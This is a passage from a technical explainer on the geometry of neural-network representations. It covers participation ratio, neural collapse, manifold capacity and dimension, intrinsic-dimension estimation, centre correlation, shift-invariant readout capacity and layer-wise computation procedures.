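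Raju found that models with higher participation ratios tended to be less stable on all six datasets, although using more dimensions might be expected to leave useful variation in both halves and make models more stable. The rank correlation between stability and the participation ratio averaged −0.36 and ranged from −0.29 to −0.47. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, DINOv2, a family of transformers trained without labels, had the highest participation ratio of 36 model families and the lowest stability. Its ratio was 99, compared with an average of 52. On satellite images, its ratio was 16 and its stability was among the highest.

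The negative correlation may arise because, when a few directions dominate and each involves many neurons, both halves of the neurons contain those directions and give similar distances. But this depends on how the directions align with the neurons. Raju rotated one stable representation so that each axis matched one eigenvector. The eigenvalues, and hence the participation ratio, did not change, but stability fell from 0.90 to nearly zero. The correlation is therefore a tendency among existing models, and a layer's participation ratio does not determine how well a random half of its neurons would represent the images.

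### One class or all classes together

The within-class participation ratio describes the cloud of a single class, and researchers usually average it over classes. The pooled ratio describes the images of all classes together. Pooling adds the differences between class centres to the variation inside each class. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, write this as

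total covariance = between-class covariance + within-class covariance.

The between-class part is the covariance of the class means, and the within-class part is the average of the classes' own covariance matrices.

The pooled ratio can be larger or smaller than the within-class ratio. If ten classes share a centre and each stretches along a line perpendicular to the others, the within-class ratio is 1 and the pooled ratio is 10. If two classes each vary equally in 20 directions but have centres very far apart, the within-class ratio is 20, but the pooled ratio is close to 1 because nearly all the pooled variance lies along the line between the centres.

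Neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues found late in training, gives the pooled ratio an exact value. They trained VGG networks, ResNets and DenseNets on seven image datasets, and continued long after the networks classified almost all the training images correctly. In the last hidden layer, each class's activation vectors moved towards their class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, moved towards equal lengths and equal angles. For C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two means approached −1/(C − 1), which is the widest equal separation possible for C vectors. Three such means form an equilateral triangle, and four form a regular tetrahedron.

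The dot-product formula gives the ratio for this arrangement. Assume that the collapse is complete, that the classes have equal numbers of images, and that each centred mean has length 1. The average squared length is then 1. For any given class, the squared dot product is 1 with itself and 1/(C − 1)² with each of the C − 1 others, so the average is

(1/C) × [1 + (C − 1)/(C − 1)²] = 1/(C − 1).

The pooled participation ratio is therefore C − 1, which is 9 for ten classes and 999 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. A low pooled ratio is not a general sign of collapse, because with a thousand classes, a layer that has lost nearly all variation within classes could have a higher pooled ratio than any layer before it.

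C − 1 is also the most that class means alone can contribute, because C points measured from their own average span at most C − 1 directions. A pooled ratio above C − 1 must therefore include variation within classes. DINOv2's ratio of 99 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 is an example, as is the average of 52 across families.

The ratio can also be lower than C − 1 when the classes are related. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*, studied this in recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. With three unrelated categories, the networks' internal states filled a triangle, and in an artificial version of the task two directions accounted for more than 97 per cent of the variance. But for star ratings from one to five, the states lay mostly in a plane, rather than in the four dimensions that five unrelated classes would need.

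As a class collapses, the variation that its within-class ratio describes shrinks. The remaining variation may lie along one direction or hundreds, with almost no effect on separation. The two ratios can therefore move in opposite directions from one layer to the next. The following table gives a made-up example with ten classes, which all vary along the same directions, perpendicular to those that separate their means.

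| | Variance within each class | Variance between class means | Within-class ratio | Pooled ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layer | 1 in each of 20 directions | 0.1 in each of 9 directions | 20 | 21.7 |
| Later layer | 0.01 in each of 100 directions | 10 in each of 9 directions | 100 | 9.2 |

The total variance within a class has fallen from 20 to 1, while the variance between the class means has risen from 0.9 to 90. This change matters most for a linear readout, but neither participation ratio shows it. A reader could infer from the within-class ratio that the classes have expanded, and from the pooled ratio that the representation has become simpler.

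### The dimension in the capacity formula

The manifold dimension D of capacity theory describes one class at a time, so it should be compared with the within-class participation ratio. An ellipsoid is a convenient test case because its D has a simple formula. Let its semi-axes be r₁, r₂, …, in units of the distance from the origin to its centre.

D is the average squared component of a random Gaussian vector t in the direction of the anchor point. For a small ellipsoid, the anchor point is the place where a plane perpendicular to t first touches the surface when it approaches from the side opposite to t. The coordinate of this point along axis i is proportional to −rᵢ²tᵢ. Substituting it into the definition gives

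D = average of (Σ rᵢ²tᵢ²)² / Σ rᵢ⁴tᵢ².

When many axes contribute to these sums, the random values tᵢ² average out and can be replaced by their mean, which is 1. The result is

D ≈ (Σ rᵢ²)² / Σ rᵢ⁴,

which is the participation ratio of the squared semi-axes. If points cover an ellipsoid in the way that stretching an evenly covered sphere would produce, their variance along each axis is proportional to rᵢ². D then equals the ordinary participation ratio of the cloud.

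Larger ellipsoids need a correction, because the separating hyperplane has to turn to avoid cutting through them. This reduces the component of the weight vector along axis i by a factor of 1 + rᵢ². Chung and colleagues showed that the dimension becomes

D ≈ (Σ gᵢ)² / Σ gᵢ², with gᵢ = rᵢ²/(1 + rᵢ²).

D is approximately the participation ratio when every rᵢ is small, because gᵢ is then almost equal to rᵢ². As every rᵢ becomes large, each gᵢ approaches 1 and D approaches the number of axes.

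For the ellipsoid described earlier, with 10 long axes and 190 axes a tenth as long, the formula gives these values:

| Length of the long semi-axes | Participation ratio | Manifold dimension D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.1 | 14.2 |
| 1 | 14.1 | 19 |
| 3 | 14.1 | 65 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 192 |

The gap can be wider still when one axis dominates. If the squared semi-axes are in the proportions of the earlier example, one of 100 and a hundred of 1, the participation ratio is 3.96 at every size, while the formula gives a D ranging from about 4 for very small ellipsoids to 101 for very large ones. The figure of 4 is too low because the formula replaces each tᵢ² by its average, 1, which is a poor approximation when there is only one long axis. In about 8 per cent of draws, t has such a small component along the long axis that the short axes mostly determine the anchor point. In those draws, the squared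 component of t in the direction of the anchor point is often far above 4 and can reach about 100. Averaging the full expression instead gives a D of about 14 for the smallest ellipsoids. For the ellipsoid with ten long axes, the same calculation changes D only from 14.1 to about 14.3.

Chung and colleagues also took semi-axes from a real convolutional network, GoogLeNet, using the responses of its 1,024 last-layer neurons to images of one ImageNet class. The ellipsoid had 1,023 axes, but its dimension at small sizes was only about 15. When they multiplied all the semi-axes by a common factor, the dimension rose quickly once the factor exceeded about 0.03, and it approached 1,023 for factors above 10. The ratio computed from the spectrum would have stayed at 15 throughout.

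For other shapes, the participation ratio can be much too high. Suppose a class has 200 images, all equally far from the centre, with one on each side of it along each of 100 perpendicular axes. All 100 eigenvalues are equal, so the ratio is 100. But a plane approaching the convex hull of these points usually touches only one corner, on the axis where t has its largest component. Chung and colleagues showed that D for small manifolds of this kind is only about 2 ln 100, or roughly 9. It rises to 100 as the manifold grows. This case is relevant to measured class manifolds because they are also convex hulls of a limited number of images.

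The within-class participation ratio is a reasonable substitute for the manifold dimension D when class clouds are small, roughly ellipsoidal and not dominated by one or two directions. But calculating capacity also requires the manifold radius, which the ratio does not provide.

### Intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point within a cloud. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) illustrates it with the cities of the world. The paper describes their positions by three coordinates in space, but two, such as latitude and longitude, are enough because the cities lie on a sphere. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but its participation ratio is 2 because its variance is equal in two directions.

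The difference is larger for a curve that winds through more directions. Chung and colleagues modelled the responses of neurons to an object rotated by an angle θ as a closed curve with coordinates cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ and so on. With 50 frequencies of equal strength, the curve has an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a participation ratio of 100. Its manifold dimension is about 9 when the curve is small and approaches 100 when it is large. A hyperplane cannot bend to follow the curve, so the curve's intrinsic dimension is a poor guide to how hard it is to separate from others.

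The participation ratio and intrinsic dimension also respond differently to a network's operations. Suppose an input t varies evenly between −1 and 1, and two ReLU neurons receive t and −t. Their outputs trace an L-shape, with one arm along each neuron's axis. The participation ratio rises from 1 to about 1.5 because the line now has a corner, but the intrinsic dimension stays at 1 because one coordinate still specifies every point. More generally, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) proved in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that intrinsic dimension cannot increase through layers that stretch distances by at most a fixed factor, which include convolutions, ReLUs and pooling.

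TwoNN, a widely used method for estimating intrinsic dimension, uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*. It assumes that the density of points is roughly constant out to the second neighbour. Let μ be the distance to the second neighbour divided by the distance to the first. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball grows as its radius to the power d, so the chance that μ exceeds m is m^(−d). For half of the points on a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first. The fraction is a quarter on a plane and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The average of ln μ is 1/d, so inverting the measured average gives an estimate of d. Curvature has little effect if the neighbours are close enough for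 the manifold between them to be almost flat.

In practice, the neighbours are often too far apart or too noisy. *Measuring the Symmetry--Data Exchange Rate* (2026) describes a test of TwoNN on 500 points from spheres of known dimension, placed in a 32-dimensional space with a little added noise. TwoNN overestimated dimensions between 1 and 8 by factors of roughly 2 to 18, and gave 18.7 for a true dimension of 1. This is unsurprising given the scale of the noise. On a circle of radius 1, 500 evenly spaced points would be about 0.013 apart, but noise of 0.05 in each of 32 coordinates would typically move two points about 0.4 apart, so the distances between nearest neighbours would mainly reflect the noise. The same noise would raise the circle's participation ratio only from 2 to about 2.3, which is stable but still above the circle's intrinsic dimension of 1.

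TwoNN can also be wrong on noise-free data. Schulte and Rügamer found that it severely underestimates high dimensions, and that the error grows with the true value. They also noted that published TwoNN estimates for AlexNet, VGG networks and ResNets rise over the early layers, which the true dimension cannot do. They saw the same rise for single ImageNet classes in a 34-layer ResNet, and concluded that these estimates do not even track relative changes in intrinsic dimension. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) treats such curves as evidence about the geometry of a representation and the behaviour of the estimator, since a rise can reflect changes in the ratios of distances as a layer expands the representation.

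Lee and colleagues found that the participation ratio was in some cases smaller than the TwoNN estimate, although a flat subspace that contains a manifold must have at least as many dimensions as the manifold itself. In the language models they studied, the principal components that the ratio counted explained only 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. Lee and colleagues considered this too little to describe the subspace containing the data, and did not interpret the ratios. Their main linear measure was the number of components needed to explain 99 per cent of the variance, which was in the thousands, while TwoNN gave values in the tens.

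A participation ratio can be below the intrinsic dimension even without estimation error. The ratio is a lower bound on the number of directions in which a manifold varies, and some of those directions can add little to it. A solid ellipsoid with one long axis and a hundred axes a tenth as long has a participation ratio of 3.96, but specifying a point inside it takes 101 coordinates.

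## How does the placement of classes relative to one another affect separation?

The mean-field formula uses the measured shape of each manifold but assumes that the manifolds lie in random directions relative to one another, which is not true of real classes. Two breeds of dog produce similar average activity, and in a ReLU layer even the average activities for dogs and teapots overlap considerably. This overlap can lower capacity even when the size and shape of every manifold stay the same. Cohen and colleagues showed this by randomising the centres of the measured manifolds in AlexNet without changing their shapes. Capacity rose, especially in the first layers, where the real centres were strongly correlated.

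### Centre correlation

Let x_μ be the centre of class μ, the average of its activation vectors. The centre correlation is

ρ = average of |x_μ · x_ν| / (‖x_μ‖ ‖x_ν‖) over all pairs of different classes μ and ν.

*On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues, 2021) defines centre correlation in words, as the average absolute value of the pairwise correlations between centres. Each term in the average is the absolute cosine of the angle between two centres. It is 0 if the centres are perpendicular and 1 if they lie on the same line through the origin.

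Centre correlation averages the absolute value of the cosine between class centres because the dichotomies are random. A hyperplane through the origin cannot separate two centres that point in exactly the same direction, or put two that point in exactly opposite directions on the same side. Each arrangement rules out half of the dichotomies, so both should count equally. A signed average would also hide groups of classes. Suppose 100 classes form two groups of 50, with a cosine of 0.8 between classes in the same group and −0.8 between classes in different groups. The signed average is about −0.01, but the centre correlation is 0.8.

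Unrelated centres do not give a centre correlation of zero. For random directions in N dimensions, the average absolute cosine is about √(2/(πN)), or 0.011 for N = 5,000. An example in the public analysis code *neural manifolds replicaMFT*, with 100 classes of 50 random points in 5,000 dimensions, gives 0.01. If the centres spread over only 20 directions, chance alone gives about 0.18. A layer can therefore have a higher centre correlation than the one before it just because its centres occupy fewer directions, even if no particular classes have become more alike.

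### The shared offset

The formula above measures angles from the origin without first subtracting the overall mean activation vector from the centres, although "correlation" normally implies subtracting a mean. In a ReLU layer, omitting this step can move the result from near 0 to near 1.

Suppose three classes in a layer of three neurons have centres (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2). Each neuron prefers a different class, but the cosine between any two centres is 5/6, or 0.83, because most of each vector is an offset that all three classes share. Subtracting the overall mean, (4/3, 4/3, 4/3), leaves (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and its two counterparts, and the cosine becomes −0.5. The centres then form the equilateral triangle of neural collapse, but centre correlation (ρ) is still 0.5 because it uses the absolute value of the cosine. For P centres that have equal lengths after the subtraction,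 the average cosine is −1/(P − 1), so ρ cannot fall below 1/(P − 1). This minimum is 0.5 for three classes and about 0.02 for 50.

The offset is often much larger in a real layer, because averaging over the images of a class removes individual variation and keeps whatever the classes share. Suppose the input to each neuron, before the ReLU, is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and a tenth of the variance depends on the class and the rest on the individual image. The centres of different classes are then unrelated before the ReLU, so in a wide layer the cosine between them is close to 0. The ReLU gives every neuron an average output of about 0.4, whatever the class, which raises the cosine between any two centres to about 0.86. The cosine is 0.52 if half of the variance depends on the class, and still 1/π, or 0.32, if all of it does and every class is a single point. Subtracting the overall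 mean brings all three values back to nearly 0.

Cohen and colleagues almost certainly subtracted a common mean before computing their published centre correlations, although the formula does not show this step. They also measured shuffled classes, made by assigning images to classes at random. Each shuffled class had about a hundred images, so its centre lies close to the overall mean. Without the subtraction, the cosines between these centres would be close to 1, higher than for real classes, but the shuffled classes had lower centre correlations than the real ones. The random example in the analysis code does not show whether the mean was subtracted, because its result rounds to 0.01 either way. Comparing centre correlations from two studies requires knowing whether each study subtracted the mean.

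A readout with a threshold, or bias term, can cancel an offset that is the same for every class. Each class centre is m + d_μ, where m is the shared offset and d_μ is the part that differs between classes. With weight vector w, the weighted sum for class μ is w · m + w · d_μ, and raising the threshold by w · m cancels the first term for every class. Without a threshold, the weight vector can be perpendicular to m instead, which still leaves N − 1 of the N dimensions for separating the classes.

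The offset does not harm the readout, but it can badly distort a calculation of capacity. Suppose m has length 10, every d_μ has length 2, and each class is a 20-dimensional ball of radius 2. The full centre is about 10.2 units from the origin, so the relative radius seems to be 0.2, and the ball formula gives a capacity of about 0.62. But the readout cannot use m to tell the classes apart, so the relevant distance is the length of d_μ, which makes the relative radius 1 and the capacity 0.095.

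A single threshold cannot cancel a shared component whose strength varies between classes. If one class activates the whole layer twice as strongly as another, their offsets are 2m and m, and no one threshold cancels both. The same is true of a component that is positive for animals and negative for vehicles.

### Projecting out what the centres share

Cohen and colleagues dealt with all such components in the same way. They started from the table of dot products between the P centres and assumed that it has the form

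C = Λ + C_K.

Here the diagonal matrix Λ represents the part of each centre that no other class shares. C_K has rank K, so K common directions account for all the dot products between different classes.

Suppose each of the 100 classes in the earlier example has an offset of length 10 common to all, a component of +4 or −4 along a direction that separates animals from vehicles, and a component of length 2 specific to that class. After the overall mean is subtracted, the cosine between two classes is 16/20, or 0.8, within a group and −0.8 between groups. A typical random dichotomy splits both the animals and the vehicles about evenly, so any weight along the animal–vehicle direction pushes about as many classes towards the wrong side as towards the right one. The readout therefore has to rely on the class-specific components of length 2.

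The correction has three steps:

1. Find K perpendicular directions such that, once they are gone, the remaining centres are nearly perpendicular to one another.
2. Remove those directions from every activation vector, not only from the centres.
3. Apply the mean-field formula for uncorrelated manifolds to what is left.

In the example, K is 2, or 1 if the overall mean has already been removed. The readout loses K dimensions, which matters little as long as K is much smaller than P. Capacities that Cohen and colleagues calculated this way agreed well with simulated capacities in AlexNet and VGG-16. Stephenson and colleagues also removed shared centre directions before applying the theory.

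The correction changes what the manifold radius measures. The calculation takes R and D from the projected manifolds, so R measures the variation within a class relative to the part of its centre that remains after the projection. If the class centres become less correlated from one layer to the next, more of each centre remains and the radius falls, even if the variation within each class has not shrunk. The published radius therefore already includes part of the effect of centre correlation, so centre correlation is not a separate third factor to multiply with radius and dimension.

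The method depends on a clear divide between a few components that the classes share and a remainder that does not overlap. Real classes may not divide this way. For example, spaniels resemble other spaniels most, then other dogs, then other mammals, and each grouping adds a component that only some of the classes share. The method also assumes that different classes vary in unrelated directions.

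### A theory for correlated centres and axes

*Linear Classification of Neural Manifolds with Correlated Variability* (Wakhloo, Sussman and Chung, 2022) derives a capacity formula that needs no projection. Each manifold has a centre vector and a set of axis vectors along which it varies. The theory takes as input the shapes of the manifolds and a covariance C, which holds the dot products between the centres and axes of all the classes. It assumes that these vectors are Gaussian apart from the correlations in C.

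The earlier formula finds the closest permitted vector V to a random vector T for one manifold at a time. The new formula treats all P manifolds together:

1/α = (1/P) × average of min ‖V − T‖²_{y,C}.

T now contains a set of random numbers for every manifold, correlated across manifolds according to C, with signs that depend on the labels y. V must put all the manifolds on their assigned sides at once. The average runs over both T and the labels. The subscript denotes a Mahalanobis distance, which gives less weight to differences in directions where T varies more. If C contains no correlations, the distance is Euclidean, the sum splits into one term per manifold, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

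The general formula gives a number but little insight, so Wakhloo and colleagues solved it for a simple case. All manifolds are spheres of radius r with D axes, at distance r₀ from the origin. Any two centres have a correlation of ψ. The first axis of every sphere has a correlation of λ with the first axis of every other sphere, and likewise for the second axis and the rest. With no required margin between the points and the hyperplane, capacity for a given D depends only on the ratio

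r√(1 − λ) / (r₀√(1 − ψ)).

Without correlations, the ratio is r/r₀, the usual relative radius. Correlating the centres has the same effect as moving them nearer the origin, and correlating the axes has the same effect as shrinking the spheres. In simulations, Wakhloo and colleagues fixed three of the four quantities and varied the fourth to reach a chosen value of the ratio. The measured capacities fell on the same curve whichever quantity they varied.

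The two square roots can be understood by splitting each centre and each axis into a part common to all classes and a part of its own. Only the centre's own part, with length r₀√(1 − ψ), helps the readout, because the common part is useless for a random dichotomy. The readout's weight vector can be perpendicular to the D common directions of the axes, which uses up D dimensions for all the classes together, not D for each class. Then only the axes' own parts, with length r√(1 − λ), still hinder separation.

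Placing this effective radius in the ball formula gives the following capacities for D = 20 and r = r₀:

| Centre correlation ψ | Axis correlation λ | Effective radius | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.095 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 2 | 0.062 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.095 |

The last row shows that centre correlation no longer harms separation if the classes also vary along equally correlated axes, so centre correlation cannot be interpreted on its own.

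As λ approaches 1, the spheres become as easy to separate as points, and capacity rises to 2. Wakhloo and colleagues give a limit of zero for capacity as ψ approaches 1, which is correct if the hyperplane must keep a positive margin, however small. With no margin, capacity in their equations levels off at 1/(D + ½), the value for infinitely large manifolds, and separation becomes impossible only when the centres coincide exactly.

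The benefit of correlated axes is probably smaller in image classifiers than in the table. Cohen and colleagues tested it with surrogate data and found that correlations between axes had little effect on capacity. This is partly because of the square root, which means that a λ of 0.1 shrinks the effective radius by only 5 per cent. The sphere model also favours a larger benefit because it assumes that every class has the same correlation with every other along every axis. In GLUE, the same kind of gain appears as a lower effective dimension rather than a smaller radius, so the two frameworks can describe the same change in a layer differently.

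### Where projection fails

Wakhloo and colleagues first compared the methods on 80 artificial manifolds of 40 points each in 3,800 dimensions. The manifolds were correlated in blocks, so that some groups of classes were more alike than others. As the researchers strengthened the correlations step by step, the original mean-field formula and the projection method both became less accurate, while the new formula stayed close to the simulated capacity.

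Wakhloo and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that uses no labels. SimCLR trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same photograph, such as two crops with different colours, and different outputs for different photographs. In each of five runs, the researchers chose 70 classes at random and 45 images from each. They measured the pixels, 13 of the network's 49 ReLU layers and the final average-pooling layer. The ReLU layers had between 25,088 and 802,816 neurons, so they first projected the activations onto 8,000 random directions. The samples were small enough for them to find the simulated capacity for comparison.

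The projection method significantly overestimated capacity in the later layers, while the correlated theory estimated it accurately. Because the projection method's error grows with depth, a researcher who used only that method would conclude that the last layers improve separability more than they do.

The direction of the error hints at its cause. Ignoring correlated axes would make the estimate too low, since such correlations help the readout. An estimate that is too high suggests that the centres still overlapped after the projection, as they would if the classes formed many small groups. But the test does not isolate the cause, and it does not show whether self-supervised training matters, although Cohen and colleagues found good agreement in networks trained with labels. For a new network, it is safest to check the calculated capacity against a simulated one in at least a few layers.

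### Shifted images do not lie in random directions

Convolution causes a more systematic departure from random orientation. In a shift-equivariant network, the feature maps shift along with the image. The same rearrangement of map entries therefore generates every object's manifold of shifted views, so the manifolds must have related directions.

Farrell, Bordelon and colleagues (2021), in *Capacity of Group-Invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations*, found an exact result for this case. They assumed that shifts wrap around, so whatever leaves one edge of a map re-enters at the opposite edge. An object's manifold consists of the activation vectors for all its shifted copies, and a readout must put all of them on the same side of its hyperplane. Let N₀ be the dimension of the subspace of activation vectors that every shift leaves unchanged. The fraction of dichotomies that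 a hyperplane can produce is then Cover's fraction for P single points, with N₀ in place of N.

The proof first shows that separating all the copies is possible if and only if separating their averages is possible. If a weight vector w puts every copy of an object on the correct side, it also puts their average there. Conversely, if w separates the averages but puts some copies on the wrong side, then w̃, the average of all shifted versions of w, puts every copy on the correct side. The product of w̃ with any copy equals the product of w with the average of that object's copies, because averaging over every shift gives the same result from any starting position.

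For example, suppose an object produces the values (1, 2, 6) on a single map with three positions, and its other two copies produce (6, 1, 2) and (2, 6, 1). Their average is (3, 3, 3). The weights (1, −0.5, 0.1) give outputs of 0.6, 5.7 and −0.9 for the three copies, so the third copy is on the wrong side of zero even though the output for the average is 1.8. Averaging the weights over positions gives (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which produces an output of 1.8 for every copy.

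The second part of the proof applies Cover's counting formula to the averages. They all lie in the fixed subspace, so the formula treats them as P points in N₀ dimensions, as long as they are in general position there. In a convolutional layer, a map stays the same under every shift only if it has the same value at every position. Each channel, meaning the map from one filter, therefore contributes exactly one fixed dimension, and a shift-proof linear readout can use only the average of each map.

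A layer with 256 channels on a 6 by 6 grid has 9,216 neurons. Cover's limit for single images is 2 × 9,216 = 18,432. If the readout must also classify all 36 shifted copies of each image correctly, only the 256 fixed dimensions count, and the limit is about 512 objects. The capacity is then 512/9,216, or 0.056. A threshold adds one more fixed dimension and raises the limit to 514.

This capacity equals 2/36, the value for classes of 36 unrelated points, even though the shifted copies of an image are closely related. It stays the same even if the maps are almost uniform, so that a shift barely changes them. The mean-field theory would give a capacity close to 2 for such objects because their manifolds are tiny, but the true limit is still 512 objects because the centres are confined to 256 of the 9,216 dimensions.

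Centre correlation is an average over pairs of classes, so it cannot show that all the centres together occupy too few dimensions. If the map averages vary independently once the overall mean is subtracted, the typical absolute cosine between centres in 256 dimensions is about 0.05, which seems harmless. Projecting out a few shared components does not help either, because the centres share a subspace with hundreds of dimensions and no small set of directions stands out.

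Farrell and colleagues tested the theorem by counting how many of 100 random dichotomies a linear classifier could produce. They did this for 40 objects with a convolutional layer that had random weights, then for 20 objects with the first layer of a VGG-11 network trained on CIFAR-10. In both cases, they changed the number of channels and made the convolutions wrap around at the borders. The measured fractions matched Cover's formula with N₀ equal to the number of channels. The match depended on the ReLU, because without it each map's average would be a weighted sum of the three colour channels' averages, and the centres would span only three dimensions however many filters the layer had.

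The theorem concerns one image per object, but the argument extends to a class of many photographs and all their shifted copies. The readout must then separate clouds of map averages in 256 dimensions, which is at least as hard as separating single points there. A readout that works for every shift also works for shifts of one or two positions, so restricting the shifts to that range allows at least as many dichotomies.

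### Pooling, padding and fully connected layers

Average pooling replaces each small patch of a map with its mean. This leaves the average of the whole map unchanged, so the layer keeps all its fixed dimensions and the same fraction of dichotomies remains separable, but the layer has fewer neurons. With 2 by 2 patches, the 6 by 6 maps become 3 by 3, and the layer shrinks from 9,216 neurons to 2,304. It can still separate about 512 objects, so its capacity per neuron rises fourfold, from 0.056 to 0.22.

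Max pooling can lower the fraction because the average of a pooled map depends on how the object lines up with the patches. For example, if a map has four positions with the values (5, 4, 0, 1), pooling neighbouring pairs gives (5, 1), with an average of 3. If the object moves by one position, the map becomes (1, 5, 4, 0), and pooling gives (5, 4), with an average of 4.5. The readout now receives two different points for one object, where it previously received one. Average pooling gives an average of 2.5 in both positions.

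Patches of 2 by 2 on a two-dimensional map allow four alignments, so each object can produce up to four points in the fixed subspace, and all of them must lie on the same side of the separating hyperplane. Farrell and colleagues proved that the separable fraction is at most Cover's fraction for N₀ dimensions, which applies if the four points coincide, and at least the fraction for N₀/4. In the example with 256 channels, the limit is therefore between about 128 and 512 objects. Their simulations with max pooling fell within these bounds.

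Max pooling does not necessarily lower capacity when it is measured as the number of objects per neuron (P/N). With 2,304 neurons left after pooling, 128 objects correspond to a capacity of 0.056, the same as before pooling, and 512 correspond to 0.22. These figures are for shifted copies of single images and do not show how pooling affects classes of photographs.

Most real networks pad the edges of each map with zeros instead of wrapping shifts around. The padding affects the output near the borders, so a shifted image no longer produces an exactly shifted map. When Farrell and colleagues repeated the VGG-11 test with zero padding, a somewhat higher fraction of dichotomies was separable, but the fraction still depended on the ratio of objects to channels in much the same way. The fraction probably rose because the borders break the symmetry, so a readout can gain something by weighting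 positions unequally.

Fully connected layers break the symmetry more thoroughly. Each neuron has a separate weight for every position in every map, so shifting the image no longer just moves values from one neuron to another. The theorem therefore does not limit the layer's output. A fully connected layer followed by a ReLU can allow dichotomies that no linear readout of the preceding convolutional layer could produce for all shifts. AlexNet and VGG-16 have such layers before their final readout.

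ResNet-50 averages each of its last 2,048 feature maps over all positions and applies the final readout to the averages. If the task is to recognise objects wherever they appear, averaging does not reduce linear separability, apart from the effects of padding and of the network's earlier max pooling and downsampling. This is because the averages contain everything that a linear readout could use if its output must stay the same when an object moves. Replacing the average with a maximum over the whole map could lower the separable fraction.

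## How are the measures computed for each layer, and how far does sampling distort them?

Manifold capacity, centre correlation and the participation ratio are all computed from the activation vectors that a layer produces for P classes of M images each. A class has no fixed number of possible photographs, and a convolutional layer can have several hundred thousand neurons, so researchers sample the images and usually the neurons too. Capacity can still be estimated well from a small sample of neurons, but the participation ratio can be badly wrong when the sample of images is small.

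### A procedure for one layer

Cohen and colleagues measured 50 ImageNet classes at a time and repeated the analysis with five different sets to obtain confidence intervals. For each class, they used either all of its roughly 1,000 images or only the 10 per cent that a trained AlexNet assigned to the correct class most confidently. The steps below are close to theirs, except that Cohen and colleagues sampled neurons in step 3.

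1. Choose P classes and M images per class, and keep the same images for every layer.
2. Run the images through the trained network and record the layer's output, normally after the ReLU. The pixels count as the first layer, and the last is the hidden layer before the final readout.
3. If the layer is large, multiply every activation vector by the same random Gaussian matrix to reduce it to a few thousand numbers. With 4,096 random directions, the squared distance between two images typically changes by about 2 per cent.
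4. Average each class to find its centre, and compute the centre correlation. Compute the covariance eigenvalues and the participation ratio, for single classes or for all the images together.
5. Project out the directions that the centres share. Divide each class by the remaining length of its centre, and write each image as S = (s, 1), where s has at most M − 1 coordinates.
6. For one class, draw a random Gaussian vector T and find the closest vector V that satisfies V · S ≥ 0 for all M images. Record the squared distance and the anchor point.
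7. Repeat step 6 for many draws of T. The average squared distance is the inverse capacity of the class, and the anchor points give its radius and dimension.
8. Average the inverse capacities over classes and invert the result. Then return to step 2 for the next layer.

Step 6 is a quadratic program, which minimises a squared distance under linear constraints. A standard solver returns V and a non-negative multiplier for each image. V − T is the sum of the images' vectors S, weighted by their multipliers. Dividing this sum by the total of the multipliers gives the anchor point.

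The program has at most M unknowns, however many neurons the layer has, so it is quick to solve. Using a finite number of draws rarely causes serious error. For a 40-dimensional ball of radius 1, the program's optimal value varies from draw to draw by about 38 per cent of its mean. With 100 draws, the error for one class is about 4 per cent, and averaging over 50 classes reduces it to about 0.5 per cent.

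Step 8 averages inverse capacities because each one is the number of neurons needed per class. If half of the classes have a capacity of 0.2 and the other half 0.05, they need 5 and 20 neurons per class, respectively. The average is 12.5 neurons, so the capacity of the whole set is 1/12.5, or 0.08. Averaging the capacities directly would give 0.125. Cohen and colleagues averaged radius and dimension directly, so a capacity calculated from those averages may not exactly match the one they reported.

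Public code performs most of these calculations. *Digital twins for understanding mechanisms of learning disabilities*, for example, used it to compute capacity, dimension and centre correlation for each layer of its networks. *Nonlinear classification of neural manifolds with contextual information* (2024) adapts the procedure to readouts that use different hyperplanes in different contexts. The adapted procedure first estimates the correlations between classes, then solves a quadratic program for each context and averages the largest result over the random draws.

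### Simulated capacity

Simulated capacity is computed by direct search, without the mean-field theory. At each dimension n tried, many random projections and random dichotomies are used to estimate the fraction of dichotomies that are separable. This fraction rises from 0 to 1 as n increases, and a binary search finds the critical number of neurons, n_c, at which it passes one half. The simulated capacity is P/n_c, where P is the number of classes, so 50 classes with n_c = 1,000 have a capacity of 0.05.

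In their 2025 paper, Chou and colleagues give a formal version that sums over all values of n instead of using a cut-off at one half. Their printed formula divides P by the sum of p_n, the probability that the classes are separable in n dimensions. It should divide by the sum of 1 − p_n, the probability that they are not separable, because the printed formula would give a higher capacity to classes that are harder to separate.

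The simulation takes a lot of computation. A search between 1 and 4,096 dimensions takes 12 steps. If each step uses 200 random labellings, a single layer requires 2,400 classification problems. With 50 classes of 100 images, each problem involves 5,000 points in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Chou and colleagues also consider the procedure somewhat ad hoc because the researcher has to choose its settings.

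Smooth manifolds pose another difficulty because they contain infinitely many points. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (Chung, 2017) presents an iterative algorithm for them that finds the hyperplane separating whole manifolds by the widest margin. Cohen and colleagues used this algorithm in their simulations.

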